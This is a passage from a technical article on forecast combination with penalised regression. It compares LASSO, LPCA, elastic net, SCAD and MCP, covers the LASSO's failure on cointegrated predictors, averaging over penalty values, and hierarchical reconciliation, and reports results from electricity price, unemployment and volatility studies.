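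Dividing by the standard deviation of the forecasts affects the estimates because it gives more weight to hours in which the forecasts agree. The same squared error counts 25 times as much in an hour when the standard deviation is 1 as in an hour when it is 5.

### Why the criterion matters less

The earlier example of two near-copies illustrates the effect of making inputs uncorrelated. The two forecasts had an inner product of 0.99 with each other, and of 0.80 and 0.79 with the outcome. At λ = 0.4, the LASSO gave the first a weight of 0.60 and the second a weight of zero. Swapping the 0.80 and the 0.79 swapped the weights too.

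The principal components of this pair are their sum and their difference. Scaled to unit length, these have inner products with the outcome of 0.797 and 0.071. The LASSO threshold is 0.2, so the sum gets a weight of 0.597 and the difference gets zero. Each original forecast therefore gets a weight of about 0.30. These weights stay the same if the two forecasts' own inner products with the outcome, 0.80 and 0.79, are swapped.

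When the inputs are uncorrelated, soft thresholding also gives the exact weights. A small change in λ changes each active weight by half as much, and a new component enters without affecting the weights of the others.

Uncorrelated inputs alone would not prevent overfitting. With as many components as observations, the LASSO could again fit the past perfectly, and the logarithmic criteria would again favour that fit. LPCA avoids this largely by stopping at 20 components, although Uniejewski and Maciejowska count its ability to use any number as an advantage. Even the least restrained choice, least squares on all 20 components, lowered the MAE by 8.0%, so the worst choice of penalty could do little harm.

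Using five components lowered the MAE by 10.0%, and using all 20 still gave an error 2.2% larger than using five. By the approximation used earlier, 15 useless inputs should raise the typical error by about 0.2% with 4,368 independent observations and by 4.6% with 182. The actual increase lies between the two, which suggests that the hourly errors contain far less information than 4,368 independent observations would.

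### The results

The table gives the average change in MAE over the four markets, relative to the 728-day forecast. The middle row is for least squares on the first few components, where the criterion determines how many are included.

| Method | AIC | HQC | BIC | Ex post best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO on 673 forecasts | +6.0% | −5.0% | −9.7% | −11.0% |
| Least squares on components | −9.1% | −9.2% | −9.3% | −10.3% |
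| LPCA | −10.0% | −10.1% | −10.3% | −10.7% |

When each method used the λ that turned out to be best for it, the plain LASSO was the most accurate of the three. LPCA did better in practice because the criteria selected a good λ for it. With BIC, its result was within 0.4 percentage points of the result with its best fixed λ, compared with 1.3 points for the LASSO.

In Germany, LPCA did better with λ chosen by any of the three criteria than with its best fixed λ. With BIC the reduction was 16.2%, against 15.4% for the fixed value. Letting λ change from day to day apparently helped in Germany, but the best fixed λ did better in the other three markets.

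Uniejewski and Maciejowska conclude that LPCA outperforms the other approaches. This holds on average for the automatic methods, although the LASSO with BIC was better in Spain. However, weighting the six hand-picked windows by accuracy lowered the MAE by 10.2% on average, almost the same as LPCA with BIC, and beat it in every market except Germany.

| Method | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM |
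|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPCA with BIC | −16.2% | −11.7% | −10.4% | −2.8% |
| LASSO with BIC | −14.8% | −11.2% | −11.2% | −1.5% |
| Six chosen windows, weighted by accuracy | −14.7% | −12.3% | −10.8% | −3.1% |

They tested significance with the Giacomini–White test, which compares the average errors of two methods day by day. LPCA was significantly better than both the simple average and least squares on components in all four markets. It was significantly better than the plain LASSO in two markets and significantly worse in none. They show the p-values only as colours, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

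The plain LASSO needed about 900 times as much computing time. It had 34 times as many inputs, and strong correlation between inputs slows coordinate descent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the reason for LPCA's stability. LPCA has fewer inputs, and they are uncorrelated, but it also shrinks toward a different target and pools the hours, which the plain LASSO probably did not do. The choice of criterion mattered just as little for least squares on components, so the stability doesn't depend on the LASSO penalty. Running the LASSO on 20 evenly spaced windows, with the hours pooled, would help separate the other explanations.

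LPCA's main drawback is that it no longer identifies a few useful forecasts. Every component is a weighted sum of all 673 forecasts, so in general each forecast gets some weight. This matters little for a pool of forecasts from different estimation windows, where the LASSO's choice among near-copies was arbitrary anyway, but more for a survey organiser who wants to know which forecasters to keep.

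### Selection and shrinkage

The LASSO both drops inputs and shrinks the weights of those it keeps. To see which of these helps, Uniejewski and Maciejowska let the LASSO select components with BIC and then re-estimated the weights by least squares. This lowered the MAE by 8.8% on average, while keeping the shrunken weights lowered it by 10.3% and did better in all four markets. Re-estimation also did worse on average than taking the first few components in order without the LASSO, which lowered the MAE by 9.3%.

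They conclude that shrinkage matters more than selection. The test is somewhat unfair to selection, because BIC chose λ for the shrunken weights. After re-estimation, the number of active components understates the degrees of freedom. A criterion with the correct count would have selected fewer components, and the re-estimated weights might then have done better.

Re-estimating the weights by least squares should be even riskier for raw forecasts than for components. Components are uncorrelated, so re-estimation only undoes the shrinkage. When the selected raw forecasts remain highly correlated, as they can, re-estimation also brings back large offsetting weights.

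In the euro area survey, however, Diebold and Shin cut the RMSE by at least 8% by replacing the LASSO's own weights with equal weights. This is compatible with the LPCA result, because LPCA's penalty already pulls the weights toward the simple average. Both results support shrinking the weights toward equality, but not re-estimating them by least squares after selection.

### Sharing weight with the elastic net

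A user who wants to keep the original forecasts as inputs can change the penalty instead. The *elastic net* minimises

RSS + λ₁ × Σ |wᵢ| + λ₂ × Σ wᵢ²

For the pair of near-copies above, with λ₁ = 0.4, the weights are as follows.

| λ₂ | Weight on the first forecast | Weight on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LASSO) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

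A small squared penalty is enough to share the weight between the two forecasts, and swapping the two inner products then has only a mild effect. A larger squared penalty mainly shrinks the total weight.

The elastic net also makes a perfect fit impossible as long as λ₂ stays above zero, even if λ₁ falls to zero, so the logarithmic criteria have a finite minimum. But an information criterion needs a new count of the degrees of freedom, because the number of active forecasts now overstates them. With λ₂ = 0.1, the two forecasts in the example use 1.04 degrees of freedom, about as many as a single forecast would. BIC with the ordinary count would penalize them as two and might reject the pair for that reason.

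There is little evidence comparing the elastic net with the LASSO on forecast pools. In Dijk's survey exercise, selecting with the elastic net was at least as accurate as with the LASSO. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) compares them on predictors of daily prices rather than on forecasts. The elastic net's MAE was 3.2% lower than the LASSO's in the German–Luxembourg price area and 4.5% lower in Spain, but 1.3% higher in Finland. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gap between AIC and BIC on the pool of 673. The elastic net also adds a second penalty to choose.

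### Penalties that spare the large weights

The LASSO shrinks a strong forecast's weight as much as a weak one's. The *adaptive LASSO* replaces the penalty λ|wᵢ| with λ|wᵢ|/|ŵᵢ|, where ŵᵢ is a first estimate of the weight.

*Folded concave penalties* achieve something similar without a first estimate. They rise like the LASSO penalty near zero, then flatten out until increasing a weight further adds nothing to the penalty. The best-known versions are SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) and MCP (minimax concave penalty).

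The next table shows the effect for uncorrelated forecasts. Each penalty is set to remove forecasts whose least-squares weight is below 0.2, as the LASSO does at λ = 0.4.

| Least-squares weight | LASSO | Adaptive LASSO | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these penalties, a user can raise λ to remove weak forecasts without losing as much of the strong ones.

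In a large pool, the adaptive LASSO depends heavily on its first estimates. Least squares can't provide them when there are more forecasts than observations. If they come from the LASSO, any forecast it dropped gets an infinite penalty, which makes an arbitrary choice between near-copies permanent. Ridge regression gives near-copies similar first weights and therefore similar penalties, so the adaptive LASSO treats them much as the LASSO would.

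### When the series share a trend

Some economic series wander without returning to a fixed level. Two such series are *cointegrated* if some combination of them, such as their difference, stays within a stable range. *Cointegrated Regressors* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the LASSO can fail on cointegrated inputs however the user chooses λ.

Their simplest example has two wandering predictors whose difference is stable. The outcome depends on that difference, so the true coefficients are equal and opposite, say 1 and −1. The LASSO standardises each predictor, which makes the penalty on its coefficient proportional to its standard deviation. Because the predictor keeps wandering, its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the sample size n.

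For the LASSO to work on the other kinds of predictor, λ must fall as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. The penalty on the true coefficients then grows without limit. Setting both coefficients to zero removes the penalty and leaves only the variance of the outcome, which is finite. In a large enough sample, zero coefficients therefore give a lower value of the LASSO objective than the true ones.

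The usual bounds on the LASSO's estimation error no longer hold, and skipping the standardisation doesn't restore them. Chen and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to ridge regression and the elastic net, and that the adaptive LASSO also fails if its first estimates come from the LASSO.

SCAD and MCP avoid the problem because their penalties stop growing once a coefficient is large enough. Chen and colleagues prove that a version with a cap on the total penalty finds the right predictors and estimates their coefficients as well as least squares would if the user already knew which predictors mattered. The proof requires the true coefficients to be large enough to detect, and it concerns the global minimum. These penalties can also create several local minima, and software may stop at the wrong one.

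In a simulation with 300 observations and 300 predictors, the LASSO's mean squared forecast error was at least 1.7 times that of this ideal least-squares regression at every λ, so no information criterion could have closed the gap. For SCAD and MCP, the ratio was close to 1 at each method's best λ.

They also forecast euro area unemployment one to three months ahead, choosing λ by cross-validation. The next table gives RMSEs for the two-month-ahead forecasts from 2010 to 2025, using 120-month windows.

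| Method | 38 predictors | 368 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple benchmark | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| LASSO | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| SCAD | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| MCP | 0.144 | 0.136 |

SCAD and MCP beat both the LASSO and the best benchmark in all 18 combinations of test period, window length and horizon. On average, the LASSO kept about two of the 37 predictors other than past unemployment, while the other methods kept about eight.

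Chen and colleagues study economic predictors, but forecasts of a wandering target should also be cointegrated. If every forecaster follows the target with stable errors, all the forecasts share its trend. The result then applies, provided that another set of weights has the same effect on the trend and every non-zero weight in it is smaller in absolute size by at least some fixed fraction.

For such forecasts, two sets of weights have the same effect on the trend only if their sums are equal, and equal sums are enough. When the best weights sum to one, the condition therefore holds exactly when at least one of them is negative. Setting the negative weights to zero and scaling down the positive ones then keeps the sum at one. For example, weights of 0 and 1 have the same sum as the earlier best weights of −1.46 and 2.46, and each is smaller in absolute size. If no weight is negative, making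 every weight smaller would lower the sum.

When the target wanders, the LASSO should mainly lose the benefit of negative weights. It should still keep the sum of the weights close to one, because any shortfall would leave part of the trend in the errors. This matters more for unemployment, or for the level of prices or output, than for growth rates.

Subtracting the simple average from the outcome and from every forecast before the regression is a precaution that removes the shared trend without requiring a new penalty. LPCA's standardisation includes this step.

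### Averaging over many values of λ

Instead of choosing one λ, a forecaster can combine the forecasts from all of them. Wilms, Rombouts and Croux (2016), in *Lasso-based forecast combinations for forecasting realized variances*, fitted the LASSO at 20 values of λ and gave the forecast from each value a weight proportional to

exp(−BIC/2)

A difference of 2 in BIC changes the relative weight by a factor of 2.7, and a difference of 10 by a factor of about 150. The next table applies this rule with BIC, AIC and HQC to the invented 182-day path from the earlier section on the criteria.

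| Active forecasts | Weight using AIC | Weight using HQC | Weight using BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 80% |
| 8 | 21% | 97% | 20% |
| 20 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging makes close decisions, such as BIC's choice between 3 and 8 forecasts, matter less, but the criteria still differ in where they put most of the weight. It also doesn't protect against a perfect fit, because the score falls so steeply near one that practically all the weight goes to the smallest λ. Wilms and colleagues limited this risk by ending the λ grid at a tenth of its largest value whenever coefficients outnumbered observations.

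They applied the method to the monthly volatility of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2016. The inputs were the past 36 months of volatility, not a pool of forecasts. The table gives the plain LASSO's mean absolute error, averaged over the ten indices, with a separate model for each index.

| Months ahead | λ chosen by BIC | Average over 20 values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.642 | 0.639 |
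| 3 | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.739 | 0.791 |

Averaging made almost no difference for forecasts up to three months ahead. At six months it was clearly worse, mostly because the error rose from 0.678 to 0.844 for the German DAX and from 0.658 to 0.951 for the EUROSTOXX. A few extreme forecasts could have caused this, since even a small weight on one can distort an average.

Wilms and colleagues nevertheless conclude that averaging slightly improves accuracy. At six months, their summary over all methods gives an error of 0.714 with averaging and 0.720 without it. The results for the individual indices have these two numbers reversed, so the summary appears to be wrong.

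Changing the penalty to suit the data helped far more. The *ordered LASSO* requires that older months have no more influence than more recent ones. Across models with and without the other indices' volatility, its average error one month ahead was 0.514, compared with 0.613 for the plain LASSO.

### Penalised weights in hierarchical forecasting

A forecaster may need regional forecasts that add up to the forecast for their total. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, treat this as a forecast combination problem. Suppose the forecasts are 40 for region A, 55 for region B and 100 for their total. Region A then has a direct forecast of 40 and an indirect forecast of 45, which is the total minus B. With more levels, each region has more indirect forecasts.

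Li and colleagues prove that MinT, a standard way of making such forecasts consistent, gives the Bates–Granger weights for these direct and indirect forecasts. They then add penalties to the weights. Because the weights must sum to one, an L1 or ridge penalty on the indirect forecasts moves weight to the direct one and doesn't lower the level of the combined forecast. An egalitarian penalty moves all the weights toward equality.

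Their tests cover only the egalitarian LASSO and egalitarian ridge, with λ chosen on held-out data. The two data sets contain 23 series of Australian electricity generation and 63 series of Australian unemployment. The table gives RMSEs averaged over all series, with the weights estimated separately for each bottom-level series. The last three rows use an error covariance matrix stabilised by shrinking it toward a simpler structure.

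| Covariance matrix and penalty | Electricity generation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sample, no penalty | 11.16 | 24.14 |
| Sample, egalitarian ridge | 11.08 | 23.13 |
| Sample, egalitarian LASSO | 11.10 | 22.62 |
| Stabilised, no penalty | 11.08 | 22.60 |
| Stabilised, egalitarian ridge | 11.06 | 22.42 |
| Stabilised, egalitarian LASSO | 11.07 | 22.34 |

For unemployment, the better penalty cut the RMSE by 6.3% with the sample covariance matrix but by only 1.2% with the stabilised one. The gap between the two penalties narrowed from 0.51 to 0.08.
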